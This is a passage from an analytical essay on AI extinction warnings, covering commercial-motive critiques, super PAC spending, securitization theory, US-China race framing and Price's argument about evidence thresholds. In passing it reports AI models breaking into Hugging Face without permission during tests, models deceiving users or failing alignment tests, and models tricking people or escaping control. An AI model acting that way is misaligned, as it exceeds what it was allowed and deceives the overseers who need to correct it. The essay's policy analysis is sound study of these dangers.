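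2. Investors pay for power, so the boast helps a company raise money.
3. Politicians who fear a distant catastrophe write rules about distant catastrophes. Large companies can meet such rules more easily than small rivals can, and the rules leave today's products alone.
4. When something goes wrong, people blame the machine instead of the company that built it.

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that technology executives have cultivated a myth of their own genius, and imply that AI is dangerous because such brilliant people made it. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the extinction thesis an "ideological distraction" from companies' trade in personal data and their control of computing power. Like Gebru and Torres, he thinks the thesis lets the largest firms pose as guardians of safety, which he says shields them from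 antitrust and privacy rules.

The first step is plausible for AI in particular because evidence that a system is dangerous can also be evidence that it is good. The ability to find flaws in software, for example, could help a bank fix them or a thief exploit them. By contrast, the risk of a meltdown does not make a nuclear reactor's electricity any better, and nuclear companies have always played down their risks.

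The second step has less support, and El Louadi's paper undermines it. He attributes OpenAI's $300 billion valuation to investors' hopes of exclusive access to data about billions of people, not to the probability of imminent superintelligence. If he is right, warnings about superintelligence did little to attract investors' money.

### The tobacco comparison

In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) says that other industries copied them, but that AI companies draw attention to much larger future harms instead of casting doubt on present ones.

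Kayser-Bril supports this with a sequence of events. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 listed risks from AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium that none of them observed. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and then praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken much of the act.

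The sequence fits the theory, but it does not show that the warnings caused the retreat, because European leaders also feared that their own industry would fall behind. The call for a moratorium is better evidence about Musk, who was starting an AI company at the time, than about the heads of the three leading laboratories, who had not signed the letter. Kayser-Bril says Musk had used the trick before, promoting an imaginary transport system called the hyperloop to stop a high-speed train in California, though construction of the train began in 2015.

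Critics often conflate three claims: that companies benefit from their warnings, that they issue the warnings because they benefit, and that the warnings are false. The history of tobacco shows why each claim needs its own evidence. Lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release internal documents that revealed their motives, but the evidence that smoking causes cancer came from medical research, which would have found the same thing even if the executives had been sincere. Kayser-Bril cites no comparable documents from AI companies, and considers a secret agreement less likely than executives noticing that the story worked. Even proof of a cynical motive would not settle whether AI is dangerous, because companies can profit from fear of a real danger, as smoke alarm makers do.

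Executives' motives and the origins of the idea that AI is dangerous matter to anyone who takes their warning on trust. But executives have reasons both to call their technology dangerous and not to, since admitting danger can also bring regulation and lawsuits.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a product's sales claims and presents them as a threat. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, in which Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta is developing technology with an amazing power to make people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds has accepted that pitch and may help to sell it. A more useful critic would ask whether the advertisements work.

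The term applies to critics outside a company, because an executive who exaggerates the company's product is simply hyping it. It could therefore describe campaigners such as Yudkowsky, who oppose the AI companies but agree with them that superintelligence is possible. Whether the criticism is fair depends on whether the claim they share with the companies is exaggerated, which is a separate question.

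People who write about present harms can also be guilty of criti-hype. El Louadi describes current AI models as "narrow", yet lists more than 300 million jobs at risk among the harms he calls observable. That number is a forecast, and it depends on the machines being good enough to do the work. Vinsel has since objected, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that researchers who denounce technology's harms often study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, instead of the technologies hurting people now.

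### Have the feared abilities appeared?

El Louadi also argues that the extinction warning lacks evidence. Unlike arguments about motive, this one bears on whether the warning is true. In November 2025 he wrote that no AI system had shown sustained self-improvement, independent strategic awareness, or lethal misalignment that engineers could not correct. He concluded that sixty years without these things should make people more skeptical.

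Two of his charts are weak support for this. One shows AI progress as a smooth line. But El Louadi calculated the line from the growth in computing power, using a formula that already assumes smooth progress, so it could not have shown a jump from self-improvement. The other shows yearly gains on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But by 2025 the best models were scoring around 90 percent, which left little room for larger gains.

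Evidence from late 2026 has made part of the premise outdated. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is a form of the feedback that Good predicted, although people still direct the work. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks full self-improvement might arrive in 2027.

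Other results are closer to El Louadi's view. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better model's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. The misaligned conduct that Anthropic identified in its models' break-ins was not lethal. El Louadi is still right that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, but his claim that AI contributes nothing essential to its own improvement no longer holds.

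The sixty years are weaker evidence than he suggests. In 1965 and 2015, nobody had a machine that could design machines better than people do, so we can't learn from most of that period what such a machine would do.

### What did the companies pay for?

If AI companies warned of catastrophe to obtain rules that only they could meet, they should have welcomed such rules. Their political spending shows a divided industry. In the 2026 American midterm elections, two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, campaigned for opposite policies. The spending data come from Citation Needed's tracker of official filings, on its pages *Leading the Future* and *Public First*.

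| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic and its employees |
| Recorded spending | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against him | $13.2 million for him |

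Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, a New York law on the most advanced AI systems, and ran for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Andreessen's donations are consistent with his opinions, because he rejects the extinction warning. Brockman's are harder to reconcile with his company's position. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement, and Brockman, its president, then helped pay for a campaign against a legislator who had regulated the danger. This supports the suspicion that the company's leaders did not want their warnings to produce binding state laws, and counts against the theory that they warned in order to get such laws. However, the money was Brockman's own, and Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls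 Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, says that he backed away from a promised $50 million after a backlash. The filings show $25 million from the couple.

Anthropic fits the theory better. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company gave $20 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections. Its employees gave about $3.2 million more to the network's committees. But in October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the government would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. The draft would also have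 overridden state laws on advanced AI.

Anthropic's draft bill is about as favorable as a company seeking easy rules for itself could want. Hashim considers it a victory of business interests over safety, although he praises its provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some of what the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and criticizes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino also promised to revise the wording on state laws. The bill's angriest critics were AI safety campaigners, which is difficult to explain if their warnings mainly serve the companies.

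OpenAI has since moved toward supporting regulation as well. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes its plan to press Congress for mandatory "speed limits" on the most powerful systems. OpenAI prepared the plan for a less friendly Washington, as part of a publicity campaign that also renames data centers "AI compute campuses". The company may have concluded that rules were coming and that it would do better to help write them.

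POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Companies can lobby to strengthen, weaken or defeat a bill, so total spending does not show which rules they want.

### What have the warnings cost?

A warning is more credible when the speaker loses something by giving it. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The decision shows that safety findings can delay a product. But OpenAI may have given up little, because a model that deceives its users is also a bad product, and the company released a later model in November.

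The companies have also drawn scrutiny from regulators. The US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies. These inquiries followed the break-ins that the companies had disclosed, so they resulted more from the conduct and its disclosure than from predictions of extinction. They also show that talk of rogue machines has not stopped regulators from holding the companies responsible, contrary to the last step of the commercial-motive argument.

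The companies have not gained public goodwill either. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign finance observers told him that the committees had realized how unpopular AI was. Voters then rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Most of this hostility concerns data centers and jobs, though Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen included the prospect that AI will "maybe kill us all" among its causes. If the companies expected fear to make them popular with voters, they miscalculated. But executives could have had such a plan in 2023 even though it failed, so the results in 2026 are weak evidence of what they intended.

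METR judged that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating. Anthropic had a reason to understate this, because its own safety policy sets a threshold for such acceleration. A company that profits from seeming dangerous would be expected to exaggerate it.

### Do people without a stake say the same?

The commercial-motive argument applies only to warnings from people who stand to gain. Hinton and Coxon both gave up jobs in the industry. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction was "not unreasonable". In October Bengio published an essay entitled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", advice that goes against those companies' interests. Bengio runs a nonprofit that develops safer AI, so he has an interest of his own, but it differs from that of the companies.

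Ball replies that the industry has shaped the debate so thoroughly that it now seems to believe its own myth, and that journalists too readily assume its employees know best. This may explain why the public listens, but people who believe a myth are not lying when they repeat it, so Ball has to give up the charge of insincerity. He also says that the industry imposed the extinction story, while noting that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had made the case in 2014, before OpenAI existed. The companies therefore did not invent the story, though they spread it and may have profited from it.

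### Should a company build what it fears?

Other critics accept that the companies believe their own warnings, and think this makes their conduct worse. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states the objection in its title. A drug company that thought its pill had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would have to stop, and would not be allowed to reassure the public by promising careful research instead.

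The usual defense is that if a responsible company stopped, less careful rivals would carry on, so it does more good by staying at the front. According to Hashim, Anthropic has long argued that leading in AI gives it the influence in Washington to push for adequate rules. This could be true, but every competitor can say the same, and each one that continues gives the others a reason to continue. The defense also requires the company to use its influence well, and Anthropic's leaked bill is evidence that it has not always done so.

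A law that bound every developer would remove the excuse that somebody else will build the technology anyway. Dario Amodei again asked for rules on all the leading companies in December 2026, but Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can decide what to build and release, and the case for stopping depends on whether its taking part in AI development reduces the danger by more than its own models add.

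## What happens when governments treat AI as a threat?

Only governments can make rules that bind every AI developer. They can also spend money in secret, build weapons and restrict exports. The way officials describe a danger affects which of these powers governments use. Survival is at stake in both the extinction framing and the national-rivalry framing, yet the two lead to nearly opposite policies.

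### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker with some authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valued, and asks for an exceptional measure, one that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or the suspension of normal rules. Until an audience accepts the speaker's case, the speaker has only attempted to securitize the issue.

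In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a crash program to develop AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. In this threat framing, the commission was the speaker, the United States was the thing to be protected, and the threat was that China might develop AGI first. The crash program was the exceptional measure. Congress was the audience, and its agreement was needed to turn the recommendation into policy.

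The theory explains how people come to treat something as a threat, not whether they are right to. Wæver warned in 1993 that states may use this process to expand their power without justification.

Buzan and Wæver introduced the term macrosecuritization in 2009 for securitization in which the danger is global and includes many smaller ones, and the thing to be protected can be humanity as a whole. Securitizing a threat on behalf of humanity is harder than securitizing one for a nation, because no world government can act for humanity. Buzan and Wæver also thought that nations hold people's loyalty better than humanity does, since a nation has outsiders to define itself against. According to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), the political scientist Nathan Sears found that rivalry between great powers was the main reason earlier attempts at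 macrosecuritization failed. Superintelligence might be an exception, because a hostile machine would give humanity an outsider to define itself against, but this is untested.

### Threat language and risk language

Talk of danger does not always lead to emergency measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish threats from risks, and both from ordinary politics.

| | Threat language | Risk language | Ordinary politics |
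|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something's survival, often from an enemy | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can manage |
| What the speaker wants | Defense | Better management and more resilience | The best balance between competing goods |
| What this justifies | Secrecy and action without the usual limits | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise |

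They applied the scheme to 25 American texts by government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" or "adversary", and used software to count how often each code appeared and to find which codes appeared together. "Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Militarization" had 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255.

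The pairings between codes are more informative than the totals. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall, so if the codes had combined at random, any other code would have appeared with "risk" about three times as often as with "threat". "Regulation" appeared with "risk" more than nine times as often (66 times, against 7 with "threat"). "Security" appeared with "risk" only about 1.6 times as often (145 times, against 90), so it was paired with "threat" more than chance would predict. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

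In President Biden's 2023 executive order, "regulation" made up 20.3 percent of the codes and "militarization" 1.6 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the figures were 3.3 and 10.7 percent, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in that report. They think the difference between the documents reflects each body's job. It might also reflect who was president, since most of the threat language dates from Donald Trump's first term, but they call this inconclusive because one of his 2020 orders mostly used risk language.

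Scientists and technical experts usually named humanity as the thing to be protected, but they used both risk language and threat language. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, spoke of existential risk but recommended research and international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify this as risk language. They classify the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction as threat language, which is debatable because the statement uses the word "risk" and names no enemy or exceptional measure.

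The study is a good guide to the kinds of language officials use, but not to how common each kind is. The researchers chose the texts themselves and selected government documents that discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, which partly explains the high count for "security". The study uses only CNN and *The New York Times* to represent the press, and a single long report can supply a large share of the codes. The researchers also report no check on whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way. Both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research, and they recommend risk language because it makes global agreements easier.

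Counting words also leaves out the audience, whose acceptance the theory requires, and it can miss what officials are thinking. The Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), reported that Biden's senior officials kept bringing up China in private and had calculated every move to keep it from getting ahead in AI. The executive order based its reporting rules for the most powerful models on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. So the order, the study's clearest example of risk language, relied on national-security powers, and by Axios's account its writers were thinking about China.

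### Protecting humanity or beating a rival

Talk of an AI race was common well before ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including the incentive to cut corners. A ministry that believes it is behind will see safety checks as delays, even if it is ahead. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites their paper for the worry that developers will see ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them. These are arguments about incentives, and neither paper measured how much safety work a race had displaced.

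Later writers have disputed whether the United States and China are racing at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that rhetoric has moved toward a race but that no race to AGI is under way. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the contest for global dominance largely a fiction promoted by people in the West, some of whom profit from it. On this view, the real race is among American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology firms promoted the idea of a race to politicians. A 2026 anthology from the Bennett School at Cambridge, with contributors from diplomacy and national security, argues that the race framing obscures the political and economic conditions that shape AI.

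The claim that only Westerners think this way has become harder to defend. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the leaders of Chinese laboratories now talk openly about AI that improves itself. One company, Zhipu, wants its next model to train itself entirely. But jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies expect AGI without yet expecting superintelligence, and a company's ambition is not the same as a government's plan for dominance.

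What a country gains by hurrying to develop AI depends on which danger governments focus on. Suppose two countries can each develop AI hastily or carefully. If the worst outcome is for the other side to get it first, each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. But if a system that escaped from either country would kill people in both, the winner of a hasty race gains nothing. Each then does best by being careful, provided it can see that the other is being careful too, so the main difficulty is verifying the other's care rather than developing AI quickly.

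Many people fear both losing control of AI and a rival country building it first, and the policy they favor depends on how likely they think each danger is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, expects superintelligence to be extremely powerful and hard to control. Yet he wrote in 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Someone who agrees will want to keep a lead over China, and may hope to use some of that lead to work on safety.

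Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The November essay, *How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance*, warns that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan calls for cooperation because no country can manage this alone, but also accuses "certain countries" of over-securitizing AI, repeatedly imposing export controls and splitting the global supply chain.

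Qing Yuan accepts securitization, or treating AI as a security threat, when the aim is to protect humanity, but rejects it when the aim is to protect the United States. These positions are consistent, because a danger can be common to everyone while one country uses it as a pretext. They are also convenient for China, which would benefit from an end to American controls on chips. An American official could be just as selective by calling for a global ban on dangerous systems that exempts the Pentagon.

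Measures that protect one nation sometimes protect others as well. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that if a government made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, this would also keep the models from terrorists. They also note that the United States ended its biological weapons program for its own reasons before countries negotiated a ban. Other national measures endanger everyone. In an extreme case, a state that feared permanent defeat might bomb a rival's data centers. Judging a policy therefore depends more on the particular measure than on whom the government wants to protect.

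American voters will support either kind of argument, up to a point. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported a poll of 1,007 likely voters, in which 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls on AI. International coordination had the support of 55 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans. That question was about coordinating standards with allies, so the result doesn't show whether voters would accept an agreement with China, which the extinction framing would require.

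### Did the words change policy?

Showing that a speech about extinction affected a law passed soon afterward requires evidence beyond timing, such as an official's stated reason or an author who worked on both. Even then, another cause may have mattered more.

Some of the best evidence comes from Britain in 2023. The government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models in April, a month before the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The statement therefore cannot explain why the government started spending, but it better explains what came next. In June, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced an international summit. A week before it opened, he quoted the statement in a speech and mentioned the possibility of losing control of superintelligence. At Bletchley Park in November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed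 a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

Sunak himself connected the extinction framing with the summit's agenda. The measures that followed were modest: a declaration with no binding duties, voluntary testing, and a research body called the AI Safety Institute. In the theory's terms, governments accepted that the danger might be global but did not agree to exceptional measures.

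The evidence from Brussels is weaker. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement to the European Parliament in September 2023. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, cite this as a sign that the catastrophic narrative is "materializing in policy decisions". The speech shows that the statement had reached the European Union's leadership within four months. But the Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and in June 2023 the Parliament had added rules for general models like the one behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT's popularity would be enough to explain those rules.

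The Commission later appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair one of the groups drafting a code of practice for such models. His appointment shows that people who warn of extinction had gained access, but not what they changed. The sequence of events fits two accounts of von der Leyen's speech. Kayser-Bril, writing for AlgorithmWatch, treats it as a step toward weakening the AI Act, while Bareis and colleagues treat it as a sign that fear was shaping policy.

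The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped draft California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them and be able to shut them down, and it would have made developers legally liable for some catastrophic harms. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. (Bareis and colleagues misdate the veto to August.)

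SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, became law exactly a year after the veto. Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended more openness from companies. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, which include a model escaping its developer's control, and to report serious incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who report dangers. It has no shutdown requirement and does not create the liability that SB 1047 would have. The legislation still addresses catastrophic risks, but its measures became much like those for other hazardous industries. The experts' report and the veto explain this change better than any shift in how people talked about extinction.

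Bareis and colleagues also say that Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance have helped bring existential risk to the center of American policymaking. This is hard to reconcile with what the two men say. Andreessen rejects the extinction warning, and Vance told the Paris summit in 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The claims about policy come from the introduction to a review that examined the assumptions in 81 academic papers and did not test what caused any law.

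In 2025 Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, not on bias or free speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with instructions to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries.

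The official announcements show that both governments wanted a different emphasis, but not whether the new wording changed the work. The American center published an unfavorable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September, which fits its new instructions, but Trump's return to office explains both the instructions and the name. The British institute kept studying how AI might escape human control, including in the 2026 tests in which models tried to trick real people. Someone who judged the two bodies by their names alone would probably overestimate how much the British one had changed. British ministers did explicitly exclude work on bias, but they did so in the name of security, not of preventing extinction.

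### China's warning and China's plans

Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called the *Qiushi* essay the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The essay appeared on November 16, 2026. Four days later, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Most of China's new safety plans came before the essay, which weakens the case for a connection.

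- **July 24.** Zhong Yan (2026), in *Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?*, wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. The occasion was the break-in at Hugging Face, which Zhong blamed partly on America's market-led approach.
- **July 31.** China's economic planning agency promised to speed up work on an AI law, as IT Home's *China will speed up the AI Law* (2026) reported.
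- **September.** China published the third version of its AI safety framework, which covers loss of control. The same month, Chinese and American leaders agreed to hold talks on AI.
- **November 3.** The planning agency again promised faster legislation, along with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

The essay cannot have caused decisions that officials announced before it appeared. The essay and the plans more likely come from the same concern within the party, although that is an inference. The evidence about the break-ins is direct. In Sina Finance's *AI safety challenges need every country to face them together* (2026), an official from the planning agency cites the year's safety incidents as a reason for international cooperation. She adds, with some pride, that a Chinese model helped deal with one of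 them.

Qing Yuan's proposals are mild for an essay that mentions human extinction. They include sharing safety tools, letting each country choose its own rules, and beginning international cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Qing Yuan wants AI to stay under human control but does not propose slowing its development. The planning agency likewise offered companies transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under supervision. By the definitions in the securitization scheme, this is risk language about an existential danger. *Qiushi* reran the warning on its website on November 27, so its publication was deliberate, but some readers take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy.

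### Could ordinary politics handle it?

The main alternative to treating AI as an emergency is to govern it as societies govern other powerful technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is minor. They object to treating AI as a separate species that acts on its own.

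In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated an earlier position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, with more emphasis on AI's power. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects on society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Many AI executives ignore such bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology itself. Other people recognize the bottlenecks and want to leave them as they are. Kapoor and colleagues would reform the institutions, for instance by finding quicker ways to test drugs.

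They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they think it is not enough to make each model safe or to keep it out of the wrong hands. In their view, governments also need resilience, which they consider the most neglected defense. An example would be repairing weak software before anyone attacks it, which is worth doing whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or a runaway model.

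Ordinary politics can still produce strict rules. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who also hope to move AI into ordinary politics eventually, point out that drug companies and aircraft makers already have to report their test results. They think securitization would probably have to come before governments could register, monitor and control every powerful model. Voters seem to favor rules like those for drugs and aircraft. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 66 percent preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems, and 21 percent preferred the ban. When the only other choice was no regulation, however, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. Support for prohibition may therefore depend on whether legislators offer another form of regulation.

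Campaigners for a ban reply that ordinary politics is too slow. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, some opportunities to act would close early. At that speed, a law that took about three years from proposal to adoption, as the AI Act did, would be adopted after about thirty years' worth of change. China put an AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and twice promised in 2026 to speed up the work, but it still had no dedicated national law that November, as Caixin's *China to speed up comprehensive AI legislation* (2026) noted.

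The bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe are only a partial answer, because they slow only what needs the cooperation of hospitals, employers or courts. That includes most of AI's benefits and much of the disruption to jobs, but not attacks. During a test, OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face without its permission. Resilience would help against attacks, but it also takes time to build.

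Declaring an emergency may bring measures that suit a race years before it brings an agreement to stop one. A lasting ban on superintelligence needs at least the United States and China to take part. Nicolas Miailhe, who works on international AI safety, told Zhang (2026), in *If AI had a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?*, that if one side refuses to be bound, the others have little reason to slow down. Treaties are also among the slowest political measures to produce. A government can act much more quickly on its own, by restricting exports, spending heavily on its own laboratories or taking control of them.

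Legislators could avoid part of this problem by deciding in advance what would justify a halt. China's current five-year plan mentions "trigger-based" regulation as something to explore, and an American or European law could name specific triggers, such as a model copying itself to outside computers during a test. Parliament or Congress would then debate the emergency power before an emergency. The law would work only if companies reported triggers honestly and the first model to set one off could still be stopped.

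## Does the size of the danger change what counts as a good argument?

Governments usually want solid evidence before they pay for an expensive measure. People who warn of extinction ask them to act on less, because conclusive evidence might come too late. They reason that the worse an outcome would be, the less evidence people should need before acting. This principle is sound up to a point, but it supports cheap precautions much better than drastic ones.

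### Big bang, low bar

In the best-known recent defense of the claim, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks even scientists forget this rule because it lacks a catchy name, unlike "correlation is not causation", so he proposes the slogan in his title, *Big bang, low bar*. His main target is the *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of AI doomsday.

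Price uses the space shuttle *Challenger* as a cautionary tale. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people aboard. NASA's managers said they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. NASA's engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100 when the physicist Richard Feynman asked them.

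Price wants a stricter standard for a danger to the whole species, and he takes one from commercial aviation. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. With three serious accidents a year, the rate is one per 12 million flights, which Price rounds to one in 10 million. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could wipe them out.

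The comparison with flying is crude, partly because nobody knows what in AI corresponds to a flight. If it is a year of AI development, the limit allows a risk of about 1 in 100,000 over a century. If it is the release of a new model, and companies release a thousand a year, the limit allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 every year. Airline passengers also choose to fly, while people exposed to a risk from AI may not have chosen it.

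These problems hardly affect Price's immediate point, because most published estimates are far above any of these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe a 2022 tournament in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting other events, were the less worried group, but their median estimate of 0.38 percent is still 38,000 times Price's one in 10 million.

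### Who has to prove what?

Price also borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's idea that the standard of proof depends on which mistake would do more harm. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Wrongly dismissing a danger to everyone would be the worst mistake of all, so Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss it, including experts. A scientist who is 99 percent sure that AI could never cause extinction still leaves a 1 percent chance that it could, which is far too high.

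Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, anyone who wants such restrictions because of a high probability of extinction must therefore justify that probability.

Both positions follow from Douglas's rule, applied to different mistakes. Price worries about ignoring a real danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry about restricting people because of an imaginary one. The harm from the second mistake depends on the measure. If the danger turns out to be unreal, a law requiring companies to report incidents will have done little harm, so weak evidence can justify it. A worldwide ban could delay useful medicines for decades and require intrusive policing, so it needs stronger evidence. People can use Price's principle to decide when to take a danger seriously, but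 not what to do about it, so campaigners who cite it in support of a ban need a further argument.

### Pascal's mugging

If a big enough loss can make any probability matter, people can win an argument just by naming a bigger loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of simulated people if refused. Even if the threat is almost certainly a lie, the number is so large that multiplying it by the tiny chance that the threat is true still gives an enormous expected loss. Yudkowsky would not pay, but admitted he could not say exactly why.

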